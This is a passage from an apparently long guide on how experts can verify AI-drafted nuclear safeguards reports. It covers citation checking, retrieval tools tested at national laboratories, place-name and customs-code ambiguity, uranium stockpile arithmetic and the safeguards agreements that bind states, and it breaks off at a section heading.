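Published accuracy figures do not show when several citations repeat one original source. *Cited but Not Verified* and *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) both score each pair of claim and source separately, the latter as full, partial or no support. Five copies of one news agency story that supports a claim would therefore each get the top grade.

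### How many claims to check

A long draft may have too many claims for anyone to check them all, so it is tempting to check a random sample. Suppose a draft has 120 claims, 6 of them wrong, and the expert checks 20 at random. The sample leaves out 100 claims. The chance that the first wrong claim is among those is 100/120, the chance that the next one is there too is 99/119, and so on through all six:

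$$P(\text{no error found})=\frac{100\cdot 99\cdot 98\cdot 97\cdot 96\cdot 95}{120\cdot 119\cdot 118\cdot 117\cdot 116\cdot 115}\approx 0.33$$

The expert finds nothing wrong about a third of the time. The chance of catching one particular wrong claim is 20/120, or about 17%. If the wrong claim is the one about the missing declaration, the report will accuse a country on false grounds five times out of six.

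A bigger sample doesn't help enough. The expert would have to check 47 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six errors, and would still have a 61% chance of missing any particular error. The rule is therefore to check every claim the conclusion depends on and sample only the rest.

Suppose the conclusion depends on 25 of the 120 claims. The expert checks all 25, then a random 20 of the other 95. The sample gives only a rough estimate of the draft's general quality. Even if 11 of the 95 were wrong, the sample would include none of them about 6% of the time. If the sample does contain an error, the expert should look for others of the same kind, and check all the remaining claims if the errors have no clear pattern.

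Sampling works best on drafts with many errors. At the rates Onweller and colleagues measured, a draft with 120 cited claims would contain 28 to 73 unsupported ones, and a sample of 20 would almost certainly include some. As models improve and errors become rarer, clean samples will become more common, and checkers will learn less from them about any single claim.

### Retrieval with page-level citations

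Retrieval-augmented generation makes tracing faster if each statement comes with a document and page number. *RADIANT-LLM* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Texas A&M University for nuclear safety, security and safeguards documents. Software converts each document into text and written descriptions of its figures, then labels every piece with the document's title, authors and page number. The model must cite these labels in its answers. If a question needs a figure and the search finds none, the system declines to answer.

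The team compared it with three general-purpose versions of GPT-5.2 on 12 questions about the design of a storage facility for used nuclear fuel. Experts split the answers into claims and scored them:

| System | Correctness (0 to 1) | Unsupported claims | Citations that support the answer | Answers citing the expected passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT-LLM, using GPT-5 and 250 documents | 0.88 | 8% | 86% | 83% |
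| ChatGPT with web search | 0.78 | 6% | 17% | 0% |
| University chatbot without search | 0.47 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with no added material | 0.47 | 49% | 58% | 0% |

All 12 questions came from one design report, which was in RADIANT-LLM's library. The other systems had to find the report themselves or do without it, so their zeros in the last column are unsurprising. ChatGPT with web search had slightly fewer unsupported claims than RADIANT-LLM (6% versus 8%), but 12 questions are too few to establish a difference that small. The library clearly added citations that an expert could follow to the right page.

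Testing a tool only once can give a misleading result. Ndum and colleagues tested RADIANT-LLM with 100 documents in the library and found that 47% of the claims in its answers were unsupported. When they repeated the test with identical settings, they found no unsupported claims. They attribute the difference to the randomness of text generation.

The team also tried to check the citations automatically by measuring how closely each resembled the correct reference. Citations to the wrong page of the right report scored between 0.64 and 0.71, and no cut-off separated correct citations from incorrect ones without leaving most of the checking to experts. The team gave up on this method and had people open the cited pages.

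Retrieval also depends on how well the software read the documents. On 15 questions about textbook pages with diagrams, 48% of GPT-4o's claims were unsupported when it used its own descriptions of the figures. With descriptions by the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate fell to 10%. A model working from a badly read scan can cite the right page but misstate its content.

### A safety chapter drafted at Idaho

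Idaho National Laboratory tested retrieval on a whole chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical reactor. A safety analysis is the document in which a nuclear facility's operator explains its hazards and controls. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft drafting tool that ran on GPT-4o and drew on the laboratory's design documents. For one section, they also gave the same prompt to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and Claude (Sonnet 4.6), and scored all three drafts from 1 to 5.

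The Microsoft tool scored 2 for factual correctness, while ChatGPT and Claude each scored 5. The design documents limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the Microsoft draft gave 10,500, which appeared in none of them. For traceability, the Microsoft tool scored 3, ChatGPT 2 and Claude 5. Claude gave a document and section number for each technical statement, while ChatGPT listed its sources only as whole documents. Even a correct draft can take a long time to check if it cites only whole documents. These scores cover a single section, and the Microsoft tool was running a much older model, so they aren't a ranking of the products.

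Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the full chapter from the Microsoft tool. They found safety systems that belong to other types of reactor, and a power of 600 megawatts for a reactor in a facility that can host no more than 20 megawatts. They still estimated that the draft would cut the time needed to produce the document by about half, though nobody timed the work.

The team also varied how closely retrieved passages had to match the question. When a loose match was enough, the tool added plausible features that had no clear basis in the design documents. When the match had to be very close, it left out real details, such as the wind and snow loads. An office that tightens this setting to prevent invented details may get more omissions.

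### Knowledge graphs, version records and flags

In *From Data to Evidence*, another Idaho team, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, tried to make the gaps and doubtful sentences visible. They drafted 53 sections of a licensing report for a university research reactor from about 140 documents. Their system, which adds several aids to ordinary retrieval, retrieves the evidence first, and the model writes only from that evidence.

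The system's knowledge graph links passages to documents, standards and parts of the reactor. It can show that two passages from different reports concern the same requirement, even if they are worded very differently. A graph that recorded which reports cite which could also help an analyst find shared origins, although this one had a different purpose. But false claims in the source reports produce false links in a graph.

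A version record marks each document as active or superseded, and the search uses superseded documents only when the active ones lack evidence. After drafting, another program checks for quantities that differ between sections. It found three conflicts. In one, the draft gave two values for the reactor's power, one of them from a design limit that a later amendment had replaced. The program can't convert units, so it would also flag two equal pressures as a conflict if they were in different units.

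The system looks for omissions by comparing the evidence with a list of topics that each section must cover. Where evidence is missing, the model has to insert a marker. It inserted 201 markers across 28 of the 47 sections it drafted. This method could work well for a compliance assessment, where the treaty supplies the list of topics. It would help less with an open question, such as whether a country has hidden facilities, because nobody can list everything the report should mention.

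Last, the system compares every sentence with the retrieved passages and flags any that resemble none of them. Resemblance is a weak test of support. One section described the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium when it is low-enriched, a serious mistake in any safeguards document. The search had returned general guidance written for other reactors, so the sentence probably resembled a retrieved passage and would not have been flagged. Mandelli and colleagues do not report how many flags were correct or how many unsupported sentences the system missed.

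The team rewrote the instructions for nine faulty sections, and no unsupported claims remained in the new drafts. This shows that the team could repair errors it already knew about, but the test didn't measure how many errors the system would leave in a new report. Both Idaho tests also used an organisation's records about its own facility, and analysts of another country's programme rarely have such records.

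### A second model as checker

An office can ask another model to compare each claim with its source. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many with deliberate errors. On whether the source supported the claim, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of passed claims that were supported with the share of supported claims that were passed. The differences between models were small enough to be due to chance, so the more expensive ones were not reliably better.

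To prepare the answer key, Leung and colleagues had six models label every pair, and a person settled the disagreements. On the 115 disputed questions about whether a source supported a claim, individual models agreed with the person only 43% to 67% of the time. When checkers disagree, it is therefore better to send the claim to an expert than to rely on a majority vote.

Legal researchers have had better results. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that splits a legal answer into claims and checks each one. Two annotators with legal training agreed with about 80% of its warnings, and it caught 87.5% of the claims they thought needed attention. But the annotators saw only the claims the tool listed, so the test could not detect claims the tool had dropped while splitting the text. An expert who uses such a tool should compare its list with the draft. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) uses a model to judge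 separately whether a source exists, whether the report represents it faithfully and whether it applies to the case. The model's labels agreed closely with an expert's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

A checker also needs a record to compare citations with. In a medical test, *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) found that models rated citations by how plausible they looked rather than by whether the references were real. To fix this, the researchers supplied an outside record of which references existed.

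An incomplete record of which documents have been replaced can make models miss outdated citations they would otherwise catch. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models notice that an answer cites a replaced document. They used 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced, and gave the models the title, date and summary of both versions. In some tests they added a record of replacements with half the entries removed. On the 24 replacements missing from the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 outdated citations without the record but only 1 with it. GPT-5.5 went from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 from 13 to 0.

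Warning the models that the record might be incomplete helped all but Gemma catch most of the problems they had stopped catching, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still in force. The same could happen with a list of safeguards agreements that is a few months out of date. An office could run the checker with and without the list and have an expert look at every claim where the results differ.

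### Confidence scores

The easiest check is to ask the model how sure it is, or to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Lybeck and colleagues tried both with the Idaho assistant. When they asked about a correct answer, the reply was "highly confident", but they warn that a model's wrong answers can sound equally confident.

They also asked the assistant three questions, each worded three ways, and measured how similar the answers were. One question was about the stiffness of a metal alloy. The answers ranged from 207 to 211 gigapascals, all reasonable at room temperature, but none mentioned that stiffness depends on temperature. Two answers that differed only in the number scored 95% for similarity. A seriously wrong number in the same sentence would have scored about the same, so checking quantities requires separate methods.

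Another question was how stress affects the time control-room operators take to act. All three answers said that stress slows them down. None mentioned that some kinds of stress speed operators up and lead to more mistakes, so asking again only repeated the omission.

An expert who asks a model the same question several times can start checking where the answers differ. The expert still has to open the source for claims on which the answers agree, because answers from one model don't independently confirm each other.

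## Checking names, places, cargo and quantities

A draft can accurately repeat the words of a genuine document and still get the place or amount wrong. "Isfahan", for example, can refer to a city, a province or one of several nuclear facilities. If the draft ties a statement to the wrong one, an expert who checks the source may still see the same name in both. To catch such errors, the expert needs something besides the cited source, such as a map, an export-control list or the definition of a unit.

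### Places that share a name and places that have several

Software that locates an event from a text has to recognise a place name and then work out which place it refers to. Recognition has improved a great deal, but picking the right place is still difficult because the name alone often doesn't identify it. *Toponym resolution leveraging lightweight and open-source large language models and geoknowledge* reports that nearly 400 places in the world are called "Victoria Park", based on the public map database OpenStreetMap.

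Neighbouring nuclear facilities often have similar names. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its June report on Iran, covers four plants that enrich uranium, raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. The report abbreviates the two at Natanz as FEP and PFEP, the one at Fordow as FFEP and the one at Isfahan as IFEP. In March 2026 the agency saw in satellite images that the FEP's entrance buildings were damaged. A draft that mistakenly wrote FFEP for FEP would place that damage at Fordow, more than 100 kilometres away.

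A model can also merge two sites into one. The IAEA lists a waste store at Karaj among the facilities unaffected by the June 2025 attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists a factory at Karaj that made enrichment centrifuges among the sites attacked that month. Both statements can be true because the sites are different, but a draft that refers only to "the Karaj facility" would contain an apparent contradiction or omit one of the facts. The same analysis mentions a tunnel site at Natanz, built in 2007, and another site nearby called Pickaxe Mountain, so "the tunnels near Natanz" could mean either.

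The opposite error is to count one site as two. The June report places Iran's heavy water plant at Khondab in one paragraph and uses "Arak" for the same complex in another, so a model compiling a list of damaged sites could count it twice. The complex also contains an unfinished research reactor. The attack of March 2026 severely damaged the heavy water plant, which the IAEA does not class as a nuclear facility. Writing that the attack hit "the Khondab reactor" would name the wrong building, and the difference matters to anyone assessing what the attack means for safeguards.

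A name from another script can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. The Institute for Science and International Security writes "Esfahan, aka Isfahan". The IAEA spells the Iranian foreign minister's surname Araghchi, while some news agencies write Araqchi. If a person's first name has three common spellings and the surname has four, there are 12 versions of the full name, and a search for one may miss documents that use the others. With Chinese names, the greater danger is a false match, because the Latin spelling omits the tones and characters that distinguish many names. A model that finds a "Zhang Wei" at a university and another at a trading company may merge them into one scientist who runs a procurement business.

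An expert can check a person's identity by finding the name in its original script and then looking for a second identifier, such as a date of birth, an employer in the same year or a company registration number. Without a second identifier, the draft should say only that the two names match. For sites, it helps to keep a table with one row per building, listing its full official name, every known spelling, its coordinates and the dated events there. The expert compares each site in the draft with its row and must spell out any abbreviation that fits two rows.

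### Argonne's study of locations in open-source text

The study closest to this task is *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* (2025), from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. A team led by Scott Parent evaluated how well models identify locations in open-source text, and which checks afterwards make the results more reliable. The team focused on ambiguous place names, imprecise descriptions and misinformation. Its checks included comparing the output with authoritative map data and having people review it. The team concluded that models could speed up the analysis considerably, but that high-stakes uses need systematic verification.

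Argonne National Laboratory's *2025 LDRD Annual Report*, which covers the laboratory's internally funded research, summarises the study without giving error rates. The study supports checking every location that matters, but an office can't use the summary to predict how many errors it will find.

Disaster relief offers some related evidence. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) describes a system in which a model finds the place names and an agent uses the context to choose between places with the same name. The system was substantially more precise than older software, particularly for regions that the older software had handled poorly. That is encouraging for analysts who work on countries with little published material. But relief workers write so that others can find the place, while a state building an undeclared facility wants to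 hide its location.

The three problems in the Argonne study call for different checks. The expert looks up an ambiguous place name in a gazetteer, a directory of places with coordinates, and lists every candidate in the country. The rest of the source usually rules some of them out. If it says the site is 40 kilometres south of a provincial capital, for example, the expert can measure how far each candidate is from that city. If more than one candidate still fits, the draft shouldn't name a single site.

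When a source describes a location imprecisely, the coordinates should be no more precise than the description. One decimal place of latitude is about 11 kilometres on the ground, and three decimal places is about 110 metres. After attacks on the site of the Bushehr nuclear power plant in March and April 2026, the IAEA observed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Coordinates rounded to one decimal place can't distinguish that structure from the reactor. Converting between formats also causes errors. A latitude of 33 degrees 30 minutes is 33.5 degrees, because a degree has 60 minutes. A draft that gives it as 33.30 puts the site about 22 kilometres too far south.

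Map data helps least with misinformation, because a false report about a real town will pass a gazetteer check. The expert has to trace the report to its origin and, if possible, compare it with satellite images of the site taken before and after the reported date.

Sometimes the correct location is "unknown". In November 2026 the IAEA told its member states that it "does not know IFEP's exact location", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. If an analyst asks a model for the coordinates of every plant in the report, it may well give those of the tunnels, presenting the diplomats' belief as fact. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement to the agency's board two months earlier, also says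 that the agency has not received the precise location, but it draws on the IAEA's own reporting and so doesn't count as a second source. The draft should leave the coordinates blank and attribute the tunnel theory to the diplomats.

### Cargo, customs codes and control lists

Trade records are useful because they show what companies say they have shipped, but it is easy to read too much into them. Suppose a model finds a shipment under the customs code for vacuum pumps and writes that a company "exported controlled enrichment equipment". The record shows only that someone declared a shipment under that code.

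Governments use customs codes to set tariffs and compile trade statistics. Most use the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System, in which the first six digits mean the same thing everywhere and each country may add its own digits after them. Export-control lists instead name goods that need a licence before they leave the country, including many dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The lists usually define dual-use goods by technical characteristics that a customs code doesn't record. One six-digit code covers vacuum pumps for packaging food as well as some that need an export licence, and a single control-list entry may cover goods under several codes.

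If 5,000 shipments a year use a tariff code and 50 of them contain a controlled item, any one shipment has a 1% chance of containing one, judging by the code alone. Nor does the code show that a shipment is harmless, because the exporter chooses it and may choose the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose. A model may also misread the digits after the sixth, which vary by country, by using another country's tariff schedule, or it may look up an old code in a newer edition of the system. The expert should check the code against the schedule that the declaring country used on the date of shipment.

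A trade name is also weak evidence. Manufacturers sell families of products under one name, and the versions can differ in the characteristics that a control list specifies. Chemical companies sell the same substance under different names. To identify a chemical, the expert looks for its CAS number, which is unique to one substance, and its safety data sheet, which normally lists the hazardous ingredients of a mixture.

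Even a correct match with a control list doesn't show that the goods are for weapons. Listing means that an export needs a licence, and governments license many such sales to hospitals, universities and factories. Many countries also have "catch-all" rules, under which an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows it is for a weapons programme. A draft therefore has to keep its claims about the item, the list, the recipient and the purpose apart, because different documents support them:

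| Claim in the draft | Documents that can settle it | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|
| The shipment contained a particular item. | The invoice and packing list with the exact model number, the manufacturer's data sheet, or an inspection record | An engineer or chemist who knows the product |
| A control list covers the item. | The exporting country's list on the date of shipment, or a written classification from its licensing authority | A technical specialist at the licensing authority |
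| A particular organisation received it. | Delivery records and company registers, since a bill of lading may name only a freight agent or a bank | A customs investigator or trade analyst |
| The item was for a weapons programme. | The contract, the buyer's end-use statement and any later visit to the site, weighed with other evidence | Licensing and nonproliferation specialists together |

The last claim often remains unresolved. An end-use statement is the buyer's promise about what it will do with the goods, and a buyer who is hiding the real use will sign one too. If the documents support the claims only through the second row, the draft should say that a listed item left the country and that its purpose is unknown.

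Gaps in the records can also mislead. In another project described in the Argonne National Laboratory annual report, researchers tested whether a group of model agents could collect data from websites. The team had previously written custom code to gather nonproliferation data from online marketplaces. The agents could list websites to search, but struggled to interact with live sites and extract their data. Newer agents may do better. Still, when a draft says that a marketplace search found no offers of an item, the expert should check the log to see which pages the agents read.

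### What 440.9 kilograms means

Matching digits do little to prove that a quantity is right, though they make numbers seem easier to check than names. A well-known recent figure in safeguards illustrates this. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, in the form of uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine. "Enriched up to 60%" means that uranium-235 made up at most 60% of the uranium's mass.

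An analyst may want to express this amount in significant quantities, the IAEA's accounting unit. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, one significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. The calculation first finds the mass of uranium-235 and then divides by 25 kg:

$$\frac{440.9\ \text{kg U}\times 0.60\ \frac{\text{kg U-235}}{\text{kg U}}}{25\ \text{kg U-235}}\approx 10.6$$

The result is an upper limit, because "up to 60%" allows some of the material to be slightly less enriched. Several slips lead to other numbers that look just as reasonable in a sentence:

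| Slip | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the enrichment level | 440.9 / 25 | 17.6 |
| Taking 440.9 kg as the mass of the compound | 440.9 × 0.675 × 0.60 / 25 | 7.1 |
| Reading a figure in pounds as kilograms | 972 × 0.60 / 25 | 23.3 |
| Treating Iran's whole stock of enriched uranium as 60% material | 9,874.9 × 0.60 / 25 | 237 |

The expert can find the first error by writing out the units, without opening the source. The 440.9 kg is uranium and the 25 kg is uranium-235, so the units don't cancel and 17.6 is not a number of significant quantities.

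The second slip, mistaking the mass of the uranium for the mass of the compound, is harder to catch. Uranium makes up about 67.5% of the compound's mass, so someone who believes that 440.9 kg is the mass of the compound will multiply by 0.675 to find the uranium. The calculation would be right if the belief were true, and the units cancel, so only the source's wording shows the mistake. The IAEA writes of "uranium in the form of UF6" (uranium hexafluoride), so the figure already excludes the fluorine. News reports keep the distinction but make it easy to miss. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) describes the material as being "in uranium hexafluoride form", which a model could easily shorten to "440.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride". The full mass of the compound would be about 654 kg, so an expert who finds 441 kg in one source and 654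 kg in another should check whether each figure is for the uranium alone or the whole compound before reporting a disagreement.

The figure in pounds comes from PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, which gives both units. A program that compares numbers within a draft, such as the one Mandelli and colleagues built at Idaho, would flag those two figures but miss the mistake about the compound, because the number is 440.9 either way.

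About 85% of the stock was uranium enriched to 5% or less. The IAEA uses a different significant quantity (75 kg of uranium-235) for uranium enriched to less than 20%, so an analyst has to calculate each enrichment level separately.

The IAEA's figures allow one more test. It breaks down the stock in the form of uranium hexafluoride by enrichment level, and the parts should add up to the total:

$$2391.1+6024.4+184.1+440.9=9040.5\ \text{kg}$$

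The entries in the table add up to the stated total. If a model had misread a digit in the scan, the sum would almost certainly be wrong. But this test can't detect an error that affects every entry, such as mislabelling the whole column as kilograms of the compound.

### Why a significant quantity is not a weapon

A draft that converts 10.6 significant quantities into "ten nuclear weapons" has turned a measure of material into a count of weapons. The significant quantity is a unit the IAEA uses to plan inspections and set their goals, and it is the same for every state, regardless of technical ability. The calculation doesn't show where the material is, whether the state can still reach it, or whether the state has decided to build a weapon.

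Public statements make the conversion tempting. PBS reports that Grossi said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, but added that this did not mean Iran had such a weapon. His figure probably comes from the same arithmetic as the 10.6, so it isn't independent confirmation. A model summarising the interview could keep the number but omit the condition and the denial. When a draft gives a number of weapons, the expert should check the source for qualifiers such as "could" and "if", or replace the number with the amount of material.

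### Dates, estimates and the current stock

The 440.9 kg figure also needs a date. In March 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the stock of 60% material had grown from 182 kg to 275 kg in a quarter, according to Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025). Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press, in *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (2025), put the increase between the agency's May report and 13 June at 32.3 kg, which implies about 408.6 kg in the May report. A draft that used the March figure for mid-June would understate the stock by 38%, even though its source was only about three months old.

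Since then the danger has reversed, because newer documents keep repeating the same figure. The IAEA report with the full breakdown is from 4 June 2026, but its estimate is for 13 June 2025. A model that dates figures by their document would be wrong by almost a year. In the same report, the agency says it cannot provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. Its September report still dated the estimate to June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). After the November report, the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) wrote that the agency had still been unable to verify the stock since the bombing. The present-tense claim "Iran has 440.9 kg" is therefore unsupported, although PBS uses that tense and a model could cite it as a real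 source.

Relative dates in news reports also need checking. The November 2026 Associated Press article says that Bushehr is the only facility the IAEA has inspected "since last June". A model might expand this to June 2025, the month of the bombing, or to June 2026, the most recent June. The 2026 reading fits better with Al-Monitor's November 2025 report that the agency had already inspected some of the 13 facilities the attacks had not affected. The expert should look for inspection dates in the IAEA's own reports before a year goes into the draft.

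A draft can also misstate how the IAEA arrived at a figure. The IAEA says it has verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The remaining 8 kg is based on information from Iran and the plants' past operating records. A draft that says "The IAEA verified 440.9 kg" is wrong by less than 2%, but it wrongly implies that inspectors measured the remaining 8 kg.

For any quantity that matters to the conclusion, the expert can ask for the substance, the enrichment level, the unit, the date and whether the figure is measured or estimated. A sentence with all of these might read: "The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in uranium-235, in the form of uranium hexafluoride; it has verified 432.9 kg of this and cannot say how much Iran has now." A model asked to improve the style may well shorten this clumsy sentence, so the expert should check the numbers again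 after the last edit.

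## Checking compliance assessments against the legal texts

A draft can correctly give Iran's stock as 440.9 kg of uranium and still be wrong about which obligation Iran has broken. To check a compliance assessment, an expert has to establish which agreement binds the state, whether it was in force on the relevant date, which version of a rule applied, what inspectors observed, and who has the authority to find non-compliance. The answers are usually in separate documents, and a model can easily conflate them in one sentence.

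### Which agreement binds the state

For most states, experts start with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) distinguishes two of the treaty's obligations. Article II forbids a state without nuclear weapons to develop them, and Article III requires it to accept IAEA safeguards. A state that hides a laboratory from inspectors may have breached Article III without having worked on a weapon, so a draft assessment has to specify which article is at issue.

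The NPT leaves the details to an agreement between the state and the IAEA. The type of agreement depends on the state:

| Agreement | States that have one | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | NPT members without nuclear weapons | Covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, declared or not |
| Small quantities protocol | States with a comprehensive agreement and little or no nuclear material | Suspends many of the agreement's procedures, though fewer under a modified version from 2005 |
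| Additional protocol | Any state that chooses to conclude one | Gives the IAEA more information and access to more places |
| Voluntary offer agreement | The five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons | Covers facilities that the state offers, from which the IAEA selects some to inspect |
| Item-specific agreement | India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT | Covers only the material, equipment and facilities it lists |

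The same conduct can be a serious failure under one safeguards agreement and no failure under another. Brazil, which has a comprehensive agreement, must declare every enrichment plant, but Pakistan has no such duty for plants that its item-specific agreements don't list.

Some of a state's obligations come from outside the NPT. The treaty does not forbid uranium enrichment, but in 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend it in Resolution 1737. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a resolution that the agency's Board of Governors adopted in June 2026, treats that order as binding. But the order has not always been binding. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions resolutions, and they returned in 2025. Russia and China dispute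 that they are back in effect. A draft therefore can't claim that Iran's enrichment in 2018 violated Resolution 1737.

### Agreements in force and rules with two versions

A state can sign an agreement and apply it for years without ever bringing it into force, as Iran did with its additional protocol. According to a footnote in a November 2025 Board document from the IAEA (2025), Iran implemented the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, applied it provisionally from January 2016, and stopped in February 2021. A draft that says Iran had an additional protocol in force in 2018 is therefore wrong, even though Iran was applying one that year. To catch such errors, the expert has to compare the date of the event in the draft with the dates of signature, entry into force and any provisional application.

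Rules can also have more than one version. Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements under a comprehensive agreement, sets the deadline for a state to give the IAEA design information about a new facility. The original version allows the state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The modified version requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. A satellite image of a half-built plant could therefore show a breach of the modified version but not of the original.

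Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in 2003 and later stopped applying it. In June 2025 Grossi told the Board that stopping was contrary to Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, under which Iran can't change such arrangements alone. A model that retrieves only the original text of Code 3.1 will miss the dispute. The draft should name the version it relies on and state who says it applies.

### Argonne's safeguards course

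Models have made mistakes with these distinctions even in material for beginners. Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Generation of Online Courses from a Curated Set of Documents*, from September 2025, describes an introductory safeguards course for interns and new staff. Experts first chose the source documents, which included the NPT and the IAEA's Statute and safeguards glossary. OpenAI's o4-mini used descriptions of these documents to write 12 learning objectives in four modules. For each objective, software retrieved relevant passages, and OpenAI's GPT-5 used them to write a lesson with exercises and quizzes.

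Before reviewing the output, the experts wrote a checklist of what a newcomer should know. It includes all five types of agreement in the table above, noncompliance, significant quantities, the state's responsibilities, nuclear material accounting, the IAEA's governing bodies, and Articles III, IV and VI of the NPT. It omits Article II, the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. A separate entry covers the treaty as a whole, but a reviewer who checked the articles one by one could approve a text that never mentions the ban. An office that adapts this checklist for compliance work should add Article II.

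The model's objectives also met all eight conditions the experts had set for judging them as good as their own, and six of the seven for judging them better. These scores do not measure the accuracy of the lessons, and they seem too high even for the objectives. One condition was to avoid dwelling on research priorities for a specific period, but two of the three objectives in the third module concerned an IAEA research plan for 2012–2023. The same experts described parts of that module as "in the weeds" for newcomers.

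The experts then reviewed the material line by line and found several kinds of legal error:

- **Status.** The course described a voluntary offer agreement as a complementary agreement. A reader could conclude that China has a comprehensive agreement with an offer added to it, and accuse China of breaching duties it never accepted.
- **Scope.** Some wording implied that the purpose of safeguards concerns only states with comprehensive agreements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints an older IAEA document under which the agency may safeguard any state's nuclear activities at that state's request.
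- **Missing instruments.** The course left out the modified small quantities protocol and did not identify the model additional protocol by its document number, INFCIRC/540. An analyst who doesn't know which small quantities protocol a state has could accuse it of missing a report that it did not owe.
- **Terminology.** The course used "voluntary offer" for the agreement and "facility DIV" for design information verification, the IAEA's check that a facility matches its declared design. It also mentioned significant quantities and complementary access before defining them.

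The choice of documents may explain some of the gaps. The objectives list about a dozen sources, but not the model comprehensive agreement or the model additional protocol. The terminology errors are harder to excuse, because the glossary was in the collection.

The experts edited the objectives and had the lessons regenerated. They called the overview of the NPT safeguards regime "notably strong" but still found undefined terms in quizzes and an irrelevant example about scrap exports. After another round, they judged the course much better than the first draft, though they still recommended that an expert validate it.

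One introductory course can't provide an error rate for compliance work. The team did not count the errors or time the work, and nobody wrote a comparison version of the lessons without a model. The reviewers belonged to the project and knew that a model had written the text. A course also teaches general rules, while a compliance assessment applies them to one state on a particular date, often with disputed facts. The study is useful mainly for identifying the kinds of error a model made on a subject with many public documents and an available glossary. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors.

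The checklist is the practice most worth copying. Before opening a draft on a country, the expert can list the agreements that bind it, their dates, and any earlier Board findings. Reviewers tend to overlook what a draft leaves out, and the list makes omissions much easier to notice.

### A test sentence

Suppose a model's draft contains this sentence: "State X violates the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it has no Additional Protocol." The expert has to check whether the treaty requires an Additional Protocol, whether State X lacks one, whether lacking one would amount to a violation, and what authority supports the word "violates".

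The first error is in the obligation. Article III of the NPT requires safeguards, which for a state without nuclear weapons means a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The treaty does not require an additional protocol, although a protocol is binding once it enters into force. State X could be in breach for lacking one only if another text required it, and the breach would then be of that text. If State X has no comprehensive agreement either, the draft has missed the real problem, because Article III sets a deadline for concluding one. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so if State X is one of them, it can't have violated the treaty.

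The statement that State X "has no Additional Protocol" could mean that it never signed one, signed one without bringing it into force, or applied one for a while and stopped, as Iran did. The expert looks up the state in the IAEA's published list of agreements and notes the list's date.

The word "because" marks an inference that the missing protocol doesn't support. A missing protocol limits what the IAEA can find out, but it is not evidence of anything the state has done. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol together allow the IAEA to draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, the agency can't draw that conclusion, whether or not the state has hidden material.

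Finally, the sentence presents a violation as established without naming who established it. The IAEA's Board can find that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, and a government can publish its own view. An analyst at a research institute who thinks a state has broken the treaty has to present this as an argument.

If the checks show that State X is an NPT member without nuclear weapons and has a comprehensive agreement, the expert could rewrite the sentence like this:

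> On 1 December 2026, State X had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force but no additional protocol. The NPT does not require a protocol. Without one, the IAEA has less information and access for detecting undeclared nuclear material, and cannot conclude that all of State X's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The IAEA's Board of Governors has not found State X in non-compliance.

The last sentence is a new claim, so the expert has to check it against the Board's resolutions before adding it.

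### Who can find non-compliance

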